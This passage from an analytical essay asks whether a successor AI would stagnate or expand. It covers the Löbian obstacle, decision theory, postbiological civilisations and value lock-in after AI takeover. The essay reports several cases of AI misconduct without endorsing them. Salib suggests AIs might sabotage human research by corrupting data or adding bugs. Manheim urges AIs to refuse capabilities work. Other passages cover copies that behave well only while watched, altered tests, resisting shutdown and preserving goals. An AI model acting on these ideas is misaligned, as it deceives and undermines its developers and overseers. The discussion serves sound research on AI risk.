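The obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let T be a consistent system of axioms strong enough to describe its own proofs, and let □φ mean "T can prove φ". The theorem states that if T can prove □φ → φ, then T can prove φ. So if T could prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, meaning that whatever T proves is true, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

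The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ, which means "if T can prove this sentence, then φ is true".

1. Because T can prove ψ → (□ψ → φ), and can reason about its own proofs, it can also prove □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. T can prove □ψ → □□ψ, since it can verify any proof that it has. Together with step 1, this gives □ψ → □φ.
3. If T can also prove □φ → φ, it follows that □ψ → φ. But that is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ.
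4. T can therefore prove □ψ, and φ follows from step 3.

An agent can sometimes vouch for a successor that uses weaker axioms. But if every generation must use weaker axioms than its maker, the agents lose reasoning power when they are supposed to be gaining it. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes avoiding this problem by letting the successor think but not act. The maker then has to accept only particular conclusions, and needn't vouch in advance for every conclusion the successor might reach. An AI modifying itself could do something similar by limiting which parts of its code it can rewrite.

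Another approach is to change the logic. The proof above relies on the self-referential sentence and three rules about provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief follow the same rules and become inconsistent when they describe agents that can reason about themselves. It offers two alternative logics that avoid the problem.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on his observation in *Understanding Trust*. They say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew their situation.

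If such an agent chooses a complete plan for every possible situation, and the results depend only on its outward behaviour, it gains nothing by rewriting itself. For any plan that includes rewriting, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already decided everything, so it never has to trust a later version of itself.

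An agent that makes one decision at a time can have good reason not to trust itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and the experimenter erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other press is green, it should choose red, even though it would do better to choose green both times. It might therefore want to rewrite itself so that its choices matched. Demski and colleagues can prove that such an agent would not rewrite itself if they assume that these traps never arise, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and go on to try other assumptions.

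These results are about whether an agent would keep its way of making decisions. They don't include the extra computing power or new ideas that would make a successor worth building. *Understanding Trust* presents them as preliminary sketches, far from practical advice.

A successor AI is also unlikely to demand proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. An agent that insists on proof in effect requires complete certainty, whereas the AI with a 60% chance of success needed only 63% confidence. The Löbian obstacle might stop an unusually strict AI, or one so close to achieving its goal that it could accept almost no risk, but it probably wouldn't stop many others.

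### Could AIs align their successors more easily than humans can?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AIs at about human level could do more alignment research in a few months than people have done so far. They could also start with a successor only slightly more capable than themselves and continue in small steps. But errors can build up over many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives a hundred steps is about 37%. Small steps help if the AI can find and correct mistakes before taking the next one.

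An AI could also experiment in ways that people can't. It could modify a copy of itself on an isolated machine, observe it for years, and delete it if anything looked wrong. But a cleverer copy might behave well only while it was being watched, and this would be harder to detect as the copies became more capable. Keeping a backup of the original wouldn't solve the problem, because a successor with a new goal would have a reason not to restore it.

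New methods might solve the alignment problem. If Anyone Builds It, the website by Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests that a trained AI might work out how to build a much more comprehensible one. An AI could then read its successor's goals directly. This would remove Salib's main reason for thinking that AIs would find alignment as hard as people do. He grants that this reason applies to current methods, not to every possible AI. A simple goal might also be easier to pass on than a complicated one, so an AI with the goal of proving theorems might be ready to build a successor long before an AI with human-like values was. But if training tends to produce messy goals, few AIs would have that advantage.

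An AI could also improve without building a new mind, by installing more memory and faster chips or by building specialised tools with no goals of their own. Salib accepts that better hardware carries relatively little risk, but he thinks a mind running at enormous speed might come to want different things, because it would find the physical world very slow and would solve problems differently. A modest increase in speed seems less likely to change what an AI wants.

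An AI could refuse to build a cleverer successor and still grow a great deal. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for settling galaxies uses machines they think future human engineers might plausibly build, so an AI no cleverer than those engineers might be able to carry it out. It would still have to trust the copies or machines it sent.

### Replacement and rivals

Salib grants that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that perfectly shared its highest priorities. The theorem-prover, for example, has no reason to care which machine proves the theorems. But Ring and Orseau's survival agent, which wants only to keep its original program intact, would have to refuse even a perfectly loyal successor if creating it meant changing that program. Fear of replacement would therefore be most likely to cause stagnation in an AI that valued its own survival as a final goal.

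In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim addresses his argument partly to AI systems. He says that models that help build the next generation are creating their replacements rather than improving themselves, and that their developers will discard them when the replacements are ready. He considers whether an AI could see its successors as good enough representatives of its values. But he thinks that until alignment is solved, helping to speed up progress would be a mistake for any AI that didn't value speed for its own sake.

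Rivals make refusal harder, since one willing AI may be enough to build a successor. Suppose each AI is 40% sure that a successor would share its goal, so building one would give it a 38% chance of reaching that goal. Suppose also that its chance is 60% if every AI holds back, but only 10% if it holds back while others build. It should then hold back if it expects the others to, and build if it expects them to build, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable outcomes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Salib suggests that AI development may have this structure.

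He thinks AIs could cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code, identical copies could predict one another's decisions, and at first only a few AIs might be able to improve themselves. He also suggests that they might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, so that people couldn't build a dangerous successor either.

Showing code only works if other AIs can understand it, as Salib acknowledges. If AIs can't read the goals of their own successors, they may not be able to read their rivals' goals either. The difficulty that makes them afraid to build successors would then also make it harder for them to agree not to build them. Identical copies would find it easier to agree, and a singleton wouldn't need an agreement.

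The work that current AI systems do on their successors reveals little about whether an AI would refuse to build a more capable one. People assign that work, and Manheim admits that a company whose model refused could keep trying until it had one that complied, or could punish the refusal. Cooperation may therefore show only that developers trained the model to cooperate, and a refusal would be hard to interpret because they can train for that too. A better test would need an AI that could decline without being retrained and that had something of its own to lose if its successor had different goals.

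## Would machines lack the drives that made life spread?

An AI that did not fear its successors could still stay at home because it had no wish to leave. Living things fill nearly every habitat on Earth because natural selection favoured the ones that spread and bred. Humans inherited drives from that history, such as hunger, fear of death and the desire for children and status. A machine has no such ancestry, so it might lack these drives.

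The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, applied this reasoning to postbiological civilisations, whose members are machines or minds running on machines. He thought futurists were inconsistent when they explained human behaviour by evolution but expected our machine descendants to pursue the same aims with better tools. If natural selection explains why people wanted land and large families, that explanation no longer applies once selection has stopped. An uploaded mind has no genes to pass on and no infants to protect, and it can copy itself whenever there is free hardware. Ćirković concluded that most, if not all, of the motivation for expansion would disappear.

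Ćirković compares two models, which he admits are extreme and oversimplified. The Empire-State spreads from star to star, uses the resources of a huge volume of space, and keeps adding inhabitants more or less indefinitely. The City-State lives on the resources of its own planetary system, and perhaps fetches some material from neighbouring ones. It concentrates on using what it has more efficiently, above all for computation, and chooses some of its own limits. He expects it to stay interested in the outside world and watch the galaxy closely with "big eyes" and tiny probes, much as ancient Greek city-states kept agents and scouts abroad.

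### Intelligence without ambition

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has long made a similar claim about the machines that people build. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. The essay *The Selfish Machine* quotes LeCun as saying, "In AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled".

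LeCun still held this view in February 2026, when he told a conference in India that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, not because they are intelligent. ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them," and reports that he added that of course nobody would. A French article from that autumn, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), attributes the same view to him.

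The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates intelligence from desire, and thinks a machine could be highly intelligent without having any ambition. The writer Richard Hanania, who published an email exchange with Pinker as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, suggests that people have come to picture intelligence as a single scale running across species and on to machines. People who picture it that way may expect a machine above us on the scale to behave like a more extreme version of us.

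LeCun and Pinker are mainly answering the fear that machines will dominate people, but their point also applies to growth. As *The Selfish Machine* puts it, two equally smart entities could have quite different aims, or they "might just idly sit there, doing nothing". This fits the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants.

However, an AI that lacks a drive to expand doesn't necessarily have a drive to stay put. Ćirković has removed only one explanation for expansion. He has good grounds for saying that colonisation shouldn't be the default assumption, but his stronger claim, that machines would probably not build an empire, depends on whether anything else could lead them to expand.

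### What could replace biological drives

The most obvious replacement for such drives is reasoning about means and ends. Someone who has lost her appetite may still eat because she knows what will happen if she doesn't. Similarly, an AI with no fear of death could guard its power supply because it can't do anything without one. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct. He replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

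Hinton's answer is compatible with the claim that machines have no instincts. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026) contrasts real systems with HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. Even if he is right that no real AI feels anything like HAL's fear of being shut down, an AI might still make backups.

This reply refutes the argument from lost drives as a general prediction. An agent's instrumental reasons to survive and acquire resources depend on its goals, so it can have them whether or not its ancestors had to compete for food.

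But instrumental reasons and drives behave differently once an agent has enough. Evolved drives often outlast their usefulness, which is why people with full cupboards overeat and billionaires go on making money. An instrumental reason to acquire something disappears when having more of it would no longer help. An AI that wanted only to keep one garden watered would have no drive to keep expanding once the garden was safe. The absence of biological drives therefore matters a good deal for an AI whose goal can be fully met, but hardly at all for one that wants to prove as many theorems as possible.

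Machines might also keep human motives. Whether a postbiological civilisation consists of uploads or robots surely matters for its motives, though Ćirković says it makes no difference to his argument. An upload would start with the original person's wish for children, status or adventure. It might later edit those wishes, but its existing wishes would guide its choice of which ones to edit.

Language models fall somewhere between an upload and a machine designed from scratch, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk mentions in passing, without giving evidence, the argument that science fiction in the training data may teach AIs how they are supposed to behave, including how to take over worlds. But a machine can learn to write convincingly about ambition without being ambitious. Human writing also describes monks, hermits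 and people who never want to leave their village, so it isn't obvious which motives, if any, a machine would pick up from it.

The possibility of inherited motives weakens LeCun's assurance that nobody would hardwire a desire for domination. Engineers who train a system on data don't choose its motives one by one, and the agent that came to value keys instead of open chests acquired a goal nobody had given it. Still, inherited motives would make the argument from lost drives inapplicable only to some machines, and nobody yet knows how many.

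### A culture that values intelligence

Another possible motive is cultural. Ćirković quotes the historian of science Steven J. Dick, who proposed the Intelligence Principle. Dick argues that the effort to preserve, increase and pass on knowledge and intelligence is the main driver of a culture's evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Ćirković suggests that a principle like this could take over the role that inherited tendencies play in human behaviour.

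If Dick is right, a postbiological civilisation would go on innovating after it had lost every biological urge. But he infers what a culture will do from what it can do. Salib expects AIs to fear their successors, and an AI with that fear might choose not to innovate even if it could. Every culture observed so far has also consisted of living people, many of them with rivals, so it is hard to tell whether those cultures pursued knowledge for its own sake or because it brought food, prestige and better weapons.

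Even if the Intelligence Principle is true, it would support only some kinds of growth. A civilisation could improve its intelligence without leaving its own planetary system, so Ćirković can accept the principle and still argue against the Empire-State. Dick's principle therefore limits the argument from lost drives but does not overturn its conclusion about colonisation.

### Curiosity by design

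Engineers could also put a motive for exploration into a machine directly. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued since the early 1990s that they can do this by rewarding an agent for improving its own model of the world. In one version of his theory, the agent stores everything it has observed in compressed form, and a better model allows a shorter description. Its reward for a piece of learning is

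r = C(old model, h) − C(new model, h),

where h is the agent's whole history of observations and C is the number of bits it needs to describe that history with a given model.

If the agent needs a million bits to describe its history, then discovers a pattern that reduces this to 900,000, it gets a reward of 100,000. Random static on a screen gives it no reward, because static has no pattern that would shorten the description. Neither does a clock whose behaviour it already understands. The agent therefore turns away from both and looks for things that it doesn't yet understand but could learn. It doesn't need fear, hunger or an evolutionary history to do this.

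But the reward can run out. For a fixed set of observations, the total reward can't exceed the difference in length between the first description and the shortest possible one. To earn more, the agent must observe something new, which could be a reason to send probes to other stars.

Curiosity might not give an AI a strong reason to expand. A curious AI could learn a lot through telescopes, and it could generate new material at home, for example by computing large tables of numbers and looking for regularities in them. It would visit other stars only if they were a better source of learnable patterns than anything nearer.

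Schmidhuber's work shows that curiosity needs no biological origin, so machines can have it. A successor AI wouldn't necessarily have it, since that would depend on who built the AI, what they rewarded, and whether the curiosity survived later changes.

### Would an AI do better to stay compact?

Lacking these drives wouldn't keep an AI at home if it had other reasons to leave, so Ćirković's conclusion depends heavily on the advantages he claims for the City-State. One is speed of communication. A signal takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth and a little over four years to reach the nearest star. To a mind that worked a million times as fast as a human one, those delays would feel like 12 hours and more than four million years.

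Delays like these are a good reason not to spread one mind over several stars, but a weaker reason not to found a separate mind at each star. That is true at least for an AI like the theorem-prover, if it counts theorems proved anywhere toward its goal. An AI that wanted constant contact among all its parts would have much more reason to stay compact.

Ćirković also argues that a civilisation wouldn't have to leave when its star burned out. Nuclear fusion in stars releases less than one per cent of their mass as energy. He says that the gravitational field of a dead star's remnant contains at least ten times as much. If an AI could turn a tenth of the Sun's mass into energy, the supply would last about 1.5 trillion years at the Sun's present output. The Sun will become a white dwarf, whose gravity is far too weak for this, so the AI would need a neutron star or a black hole.

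This shows that an AI could remain near home for an extremely long time. Ćirković quotes the researcher Martin Beech, who concludes that a civilisation able to engineer its own star would explore by choice, not necessity. But an AI that could get ten times as much energy from its own star could do the same with every other star, so the ability that makes leaving less necessary also makes each colony more valuable.

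Greater efficiency can also either weaken or strengthen the reason to expand. Ćirković expects nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of molecules, to remove the economic need for an empire because a civilisation would get much more out of the same material. That is plausible for an AI with a satiable goal, since it would have enough sooner. But if the theorem-prover doubled its efficiency, it could prove twice as many theorems with each new star, so it would have more reason to expand.

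He also thinks interstellar travel will probably never be cheap, and points to Spain and Portugal, whose empires he believes cost them more than they gained. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated five years later that a solar swarm could launch probes to other galaxies with a few hours of its energy output. Unlike the land Spain and Portugal took, most of space also seems to be uninhabited.

Ćirković's historical argument, which he admits is his weakest, is that city-states have been far more common than empires. Many Greek city-states founded colonies around the Mediterranean, which weakens the argument further.

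The researchers Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum suggest that rapid, large-scale expansion may itself be unsustainable, according to Ćirković's review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009). In their view, a typical civilisation would remain compact or expand at a negligible rate. This could happen even to a civilisation that still had a strong drive to expand.

### Minds that turn inward

The futurist John Smart goes further than Ćirković, since he thinks advanced minds develop inward as well as lacking a reason to go outward. His 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis* proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into ever smaller, denser and more efficient structures, and would end in something like a black hole. Smart thinks this may be ideal for computing, learning, harvesting energy and merging with other civilisations.

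Smart compares the process to the development of an embryo, which passes through much the same stages in every member of a species. In his view, a civilisation that stayed in ordinary space would be a developmental failure, and such failures would be very rare. In a 2021 article, he says that the most complex networks in our history have always moved inward, towards greater density and miniaturisation.

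Chips have become smaller, but people have kept building more computers, and the buildings that house them have become larger and more numerous. The embryo comparison also needs a reason why civilisations would develop predictably. Embryos do so because natural selection acted on countless earlier generations of embryos. Civilisations have no comparable history unless, as Smart suggests, universes themselves reproduce and undergo selection, which is a very speculative basis for a rule without exceptions.

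*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies to Smart that a civilisation could turn inward and expand at the same time. It suggests that a rational civilisation might concentrate most of its activity in efficient local computers while sending inexpensive probes, archives and "seed systems" to nearby stars as insurance. The City-State already sends out probes to observe, and a probe that carried an archive and the means to rebuild would be a small colony.

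*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) accepts that advanced life might tend to turn inward, but its argument requires only that some fraction of species expand. It also points out that cosmic expansion keeps carrying matter out of reach, so a civilisation that wants to use resources on a very large scale should collect them quickly. This reason for haste doesn't depend on biology. However, it wouldn't apply to an AI content with one planetary system, and Ćirković doubts that a machine would want resources on a large scale.

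### Is the City-State stagnant?

The City-State gives up all or nearly all colonisation, but not innovation. It might also go on replicating for a long time, since more efficient computers could hold more copies in the same space. A civilisation that spent a million years improving its science and machines around a single star would hardly be stagnant, even if it looked inactive from outside.

Optimisation has limits, though. The minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase a bit depends only on its temperature. If the City-State's computers started out a million times less efficient than this limit allows, and their efficiency doubled every century, they would reach the limit after 20 doublings, or about 2,000 years. Computers that avoid erasing information might become more efficient still, but each such method would presumably have its own limit.

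After that, the City-State could still prove new theorems or write new music on the same hardware. But to greatly increase its capacity, it would need more matter and energy, which it would eventually have to get from elsewhere. If it stayed at home anyway, its capacity would stop growing even though physics allowed more. So compact optimisation can delay stagnation for a long time, but it doesn't rule it out.

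Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002) depicts a more complete halt, in which even intelligence disappears. In an essay on the novel, also titled *Permanence*, Ćirković presents the idea as a scientific hypothesis. On this view, a species keeps intelligence, like any other adaptation, only while it provides an advantage. Thinking helps with unfamiliar problems, but a skill becomes instinctive once a species has mastered it, as throwing did for humans. A species that had mastered physics in the same way could maintain its machines without thinking and eventually lose the ability to think.

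Characters in Schroeder's novel compare people with crocodiles. Humans could live in a swamp with enough equipment, but a war or system failure would eventually destroy the equipment, and the crocodiles would return because they need only swim and eat. An ancient species in the novel studies earlier civilisations, foresees this fate and tries to avoid it, but simpler descendants replace it on all its worlds.

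Intelligence might stop being useful in a very safe City-State, but something would still have to remove it. In living things, natural selection does this when an organ takes a lot of resources to maintain and no longer helps its owner. An AI could preserve abilities it didn't currently need, check its copies against the original and correct any errors.

Ćirković makes a similar objection. A civilisation could protect itself with layers of safety mechanisms, and although each would eventually fail, it could keep building new ones. If five independent systems were each out of action one per cent of the time, all five would be out at once only one ten-billionth of the time. But if the civilisation lost the wish to maintain them, all five would decay together, so their failures would not be independent. Schroeder's hypothesis therefore applies more strongly to an AI that merely tolerates its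 safeguards than to one whose final goal requires them.

Ćirković argues in *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018) that many postbiological civilisations would later merge back into the natural universe, and that the products of their culture would become indistinguishable from the natural environment. Such a merger wouldn't necessarily end all growth. If the remaining machines could copy themselves, those that did so most successfully would become more common, and they might spread from star to star without any desire to, as grass spreads across a field.

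## Could an AI that had replaced humanity get stuck?

An AI that wanted to keep growing might still get stuck because it lacked something evolution gave living things. Opponents of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, have used this possibility as an argument against it. A weaker version of successionism accepts AI rule only if people stay alive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions people who would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and warns that they might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself.

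A successionist may care only that intelligence flourishes in the long run, whether or not it is human. A critic can accept that standard and still argue that humanity is more likely to meet it. Life has improved itself from simple chemicals to science and culture, whereas people have made most of the improvements to AI. An AI that destroyed humanity might have little experience of developing on its own, and if it got stuck, nobody would be left to help it.

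### What a long track record shows

The critic relies on the Lindy heuristic, a rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time yet. In one simple version, something T years old has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least another t years, so it always has an even chance of doubling its age.

| What one counts | Approximate age | Chance of lasting another million years |
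|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4 billion years | 99.98% |
| The human species | 300,000 years | 23% |
| Industrial society | 250 years | 0.025% |
| Recent AI | 10 years | 0.001% |

The critic gives humanity an enormous advantage by counting from the origin of life. But a successionist mainly wants science and technology to continue, and industrial society is only about 25 times as old as recent AI. One could also count a successor AI as the latest stage of the process that began with the first cells, in which case its history would also span four billion years.

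*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the lineages that have survived longest have no general intelligence, that mass extinctions haven't favoured clever species, and that general intelligence creates new dangers for the species that has it. If we judged only by age, we would expect bacteria to outlast both humans and machines. But bacteria have lasted for billions of years without developing any technology, so long survival doesn't guarantee continued innovation.

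The heuristic is most useful when age is the only evidence, and with a designed thing there is usually more. Engineers can judge a week-old bridge by its steel and its loads because they have seen many bridges fail. Nobody has seen an AI run a civilisation, so the newness of such an AI is a fair reason to suspect undiscovered faults, though not to expect any particular one.

### Ants with the wits of a pigeon

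The critic illustrates such a fault with an imaginary new breed of ant that is about as intelligent as a pigeon but has no instinct to dig a nest, lay a scent trail to food, sting predators or look after its brood. If it replaced every ordinary ant, it would soon die out, because it wouldn't be intelligent enough to work out that a colony needs the things ordinary ants do by instinct. Human genes may likewise hold lessons about survival that even a superintelligence couldn't reconstruct.

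*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives this some support. According to the paper, evolution spread the value of fitness through the organism as an immense variety of mechanisms, rather than putting it in a separate module. It concludes that an AI obsessed with a single goal would never get beyond a very small niche. This conclusion seems hasty, because even the theorem-prover has instrumental reasons to monitor its temperature, power supply and stock of spare parts.

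The pigeon is the weakest part of the thought experiment. A pigeon can't study ant colonies or ask why the young keep dying, but people can. They have no instinct for building dams or canning food, yet they learned to do both. A successor AI would presumably be at least as good at this kind of learning, and it could read everything people had written about ants.

Some of the danger remains, because intelligence helps only if there is time to use it. The new ants die out if they neglect a single generation of brood. An AI with backups could recover from many mistakes, but not from one that destroyed the backups or damaged its ability to notice that something was wrong. It would also need a reason to recover. An AI with a long-term goal has one, because recovering helps it reach the goal, but Grace's household machine, which only follows rules, would go on tidying while the power station rusted.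 The ant example therefore applies better to a machine of that kind than to one that searches for solutions.

### How much should each generation change?

The critic guesses that the missing trait might be the right degree of stability. Human generations grow old and make way for their children, who must differ from their parents enough for humanity to adapt, but not so much that it soon loses what earlier generations gained. An AI that modifies itself has a similar problem. It could permanently stop improving if it is too cautious about changing itself, or its code could deteriorate if it is too eager.

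However, an AI could change some copies of itself faster than others. It could keep an exact copy of its original version, try a thousand variants on separate machines, and adopt only those that did better. If it changed too quickly, it could restore the last version that worked, provided it could still reliably tell which one that was. But if it had altered its tests along with its code, every new version might pass, including worse ones. Gradual losses, such as the loss of variety in models that learn from their own output, would be especially easy to miss.

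Excessive caution is harder to correct, because the AI's caution would discourage it from making itself more willing to change. Whether it could escape depends on why it was cautious. A theorem-prover that avoids changing itself only so as not to lose theorems can calculate that it loses more of them by staying the same. Ring and Orseau's survival agent has no such reason to become less cautious, because its goal is to keep its original program intact.

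Successionists could answer that some people might stay alive to try new designs and help the AI if it got stuck. But if the AI's values had caused it to get stuck, getting unstuck would mean doing something it didn't want. People could then help only if they still had control, and in that case the AI wouldn't have succeeded them.

### How goal preservation could stop development

Unlike the imaginary ants, an AI might get stuck without an unlucky design, because keeping its goals unchanged would help it achieve almost any long-term goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that nobody would have to program an AI to preserve its goals.

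Protecting a goal doesn't in itself prevent growth. The theorem-prover could guard its goal for a billion years and would probably spend them building computers. But growth could stall if an AI can't tell which changes would affect its goal. Salib raised this worry about building successors, but it can also apply to ordinary learning.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain why in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on how AI could make values last. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If an AI does the same, any new fact or skill might shift its values slightly. Goals also depend on concepts, whose meanings can change. Suppose the theorem-prover discovers a fast kind of proof that makes a result overwhelmingly probable but not certain. Counting these proofs may alter its goal, but rejecting them to keep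 the goal as it was may mean giving up a whole branch of mathematics.

An AI that feared such shifts could limit what it learned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe two extreme ways an institution could protect its values. It could stop any reasoning that might plausibly change them, which would end progress in philosophy. It could also halt technological and social progress altogether, so that it never met a situation its original values didn't clearly cover. This is the critic's most convincing route to stagnation, because it doesn't require the AI to be stupid or to lack an instinct.

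An AI with a goal it could fully satisfy would lose little by halting like this, but the theorem-prover would leave so many theorems unproved that it should accept some risk of drift instead.

An AI could have a reason to guard its goals, as it could to seek power, and never act on that reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a real system could resist shutdown only if it had both a policy of resisting and the means to do it.

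### Frozen values and frozen technology

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a feature of the long-term future as locked in when uncertainty about it falls sharply. They argue that AI of roughly human ability would make it feasible to build institutions that pursued a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They mainly consider what people could do with AIs that shared their aims, and don't address whether such institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. A successor AI that understood its own goals well enough might still be able to use the same methods.

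Storing the values would be the easy part. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of 11 copies is wrong less than once in a billion times. Keeping copies in different places would protect the values against earthquakes and asteroids.

Error correction can't prevent a mind from reasoning its way to new values. To guard against this, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting up a fresh copy of the original mind whenever an important decision arises. Several copies could learn the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions, and less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones. The aim is for a society to keep learning while its values stay the same.

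A society could therefore freeze its values without freezing its technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that purely technological progress would do much to change values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects that an AI that killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation. A frozen goal can even sustain growth, since an AI built to prove theorems, with perfect safeguards against changes to its goal, could never abandon that goal.

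But one safeguard, testing, does give an AI a reason to stop innovating, because tests are most reliable when the tester is at least as capable as the system it tests. An institution could make sure of this by never improving its AI. It could instead make small improvements and assign several fast testers to each slightly stronger system, though it would have to trust that their combined efforts were enough. And if it relied on an inferior kind of AI because its goals were more stable, it might need to suppress anything better.

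A complete halt may be the easiest way to stay stable for a few million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident about stability on that scale because a society on Earth could give up economic growth and new technology. Over billions of years, however, the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, and a society that had ended its research too early might be unable to leave.

A freeze could also begin as a temporary measure. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for rulers who use 10 years of secure power to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. If their risk of losing control is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, they have about an 81% chance of keeping control forever. If the risk stayed at 10%, they would have only a 12% chance of lasting 20 periods. An AI that suspended research to protect its goals might never resume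 it if it used each pause to strengthen the ban.

Restrictions that people wanted on AI might also outlast humanity. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could assure other countries that its AI won't help it trample on them. It describes a guarantee that each AI would pass on by refusing to help build a successor that lacked it. According to the paper, this would probably be even harder than steering a single system reliably, and the same technique could lock in bad principles.

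How long any of this would last is uncertain. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, treats lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. Drift would make permanent stagnation less likely, since a new goal could give an AI new reasons to grow.

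### Would a central power forbid colonies?

A civilisation could also forbid colonisation while it went on developing at home. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks humans' descendants are likely to form a strong world government that manages economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo this by letting their populations explode, adopting other values and outcompeting industries at home. Their independence would also lower the status of the central rulers. The rulers would therefore want either to control colonies tightly or to ban them.

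Distance makes tight control very difficult. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* compares the problem to reporting a robbery to police who don't turn up for three weeks. A call for help from the nearest star would take more than eight years to get an answer, and one from Andromeda would take about five million years.

A single failure could also defeat the whole policy, because one colony that escaped control could spread without limit. If each colony had a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping, there would be a 1% chance of at least one escape among ten colonies, and an escape would be almost certain among 10,000. Hanson concludes that the authorities would be strongly tempted to ban colonisation beyond some manageable distance. The blog post *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* already proposes such a ban.

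Only some of Hanson's reasons apply to a successor AI. A singleton with no society around it would have no rulers anxious about their status and no home industries to protect. It would still face the danger of value drift, which might also make the theorem-prover hesitate to launch a probe.

One way around the problem is to send the central authority along with the colonists. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System should carry a superintelligent overseer. The overseer would keep decisive power over the new colony, prevent a short list of very serious harms, and let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. Enforcement would then be local, so distance from the Solar System would matter much less. More simply, a singleton could send a copy of itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that colonisation across many galaxies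 is consistent with fixed values, as long as each expedition's values are stable.

The overseers don't eliminate the risk of a single failure. Identical overseers may all have the same bug, but using different designs raises the chance that at least one is faulty. *A nightwatchman on every probe* makes strong guarantees of reliability a condition of the whole scheme. It also suggests waiting to launch until the civilisation is near technological maturity, so even a plan for controlled expansion could begin with a long period at home.

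A looser form of control might be possible for a population of separate AIs. Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* replies to the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who fears that expansion into space would lead to interplanetary war and totalitarian government. Crawford thinks suitable institutions could reduce these risks, and favours a federal system over a ban on expansion or complete independence. But a federation still needs a way to deal with a member that breaks the rules, and the nearest other member may be years away.

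Hanson grants that a ban on colonisation would put a civilisation at a great disadvantage if it met one that had kept expanding. He suspects that people would ignore a danger perhaps a billion years away. An AI that gave full weight to the distant future would have less reason to ignore it. Such an AI could prevent runaway colonies by occupying the territory before anyone else did. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that unauthorised space travel probably wouldn't threaten an institution that already controlled everything within reach. A fear of losing control could therefore lead to a ban on colonisation or to a rush to complete it.

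### Could the machines keep themselves running?

An AI could also get stuck because it lacked the means to grow. If it removed humanity before it could run mines, factories and power plants, it would decline however much it wanted to grow. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a population of AIs as self-sufficient if, with their machines, they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would have to repair their power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the robots that did all this work.

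A population of robots that could do nearly all the work of replacing itself would still shrink. Suppose robots last five years and each builds an average of 0.9 replacements in that time. After 50 years, only 35% of the population would be left. If each built an average of 1.1 replacements, the population would grow to 2.6 times its original size.

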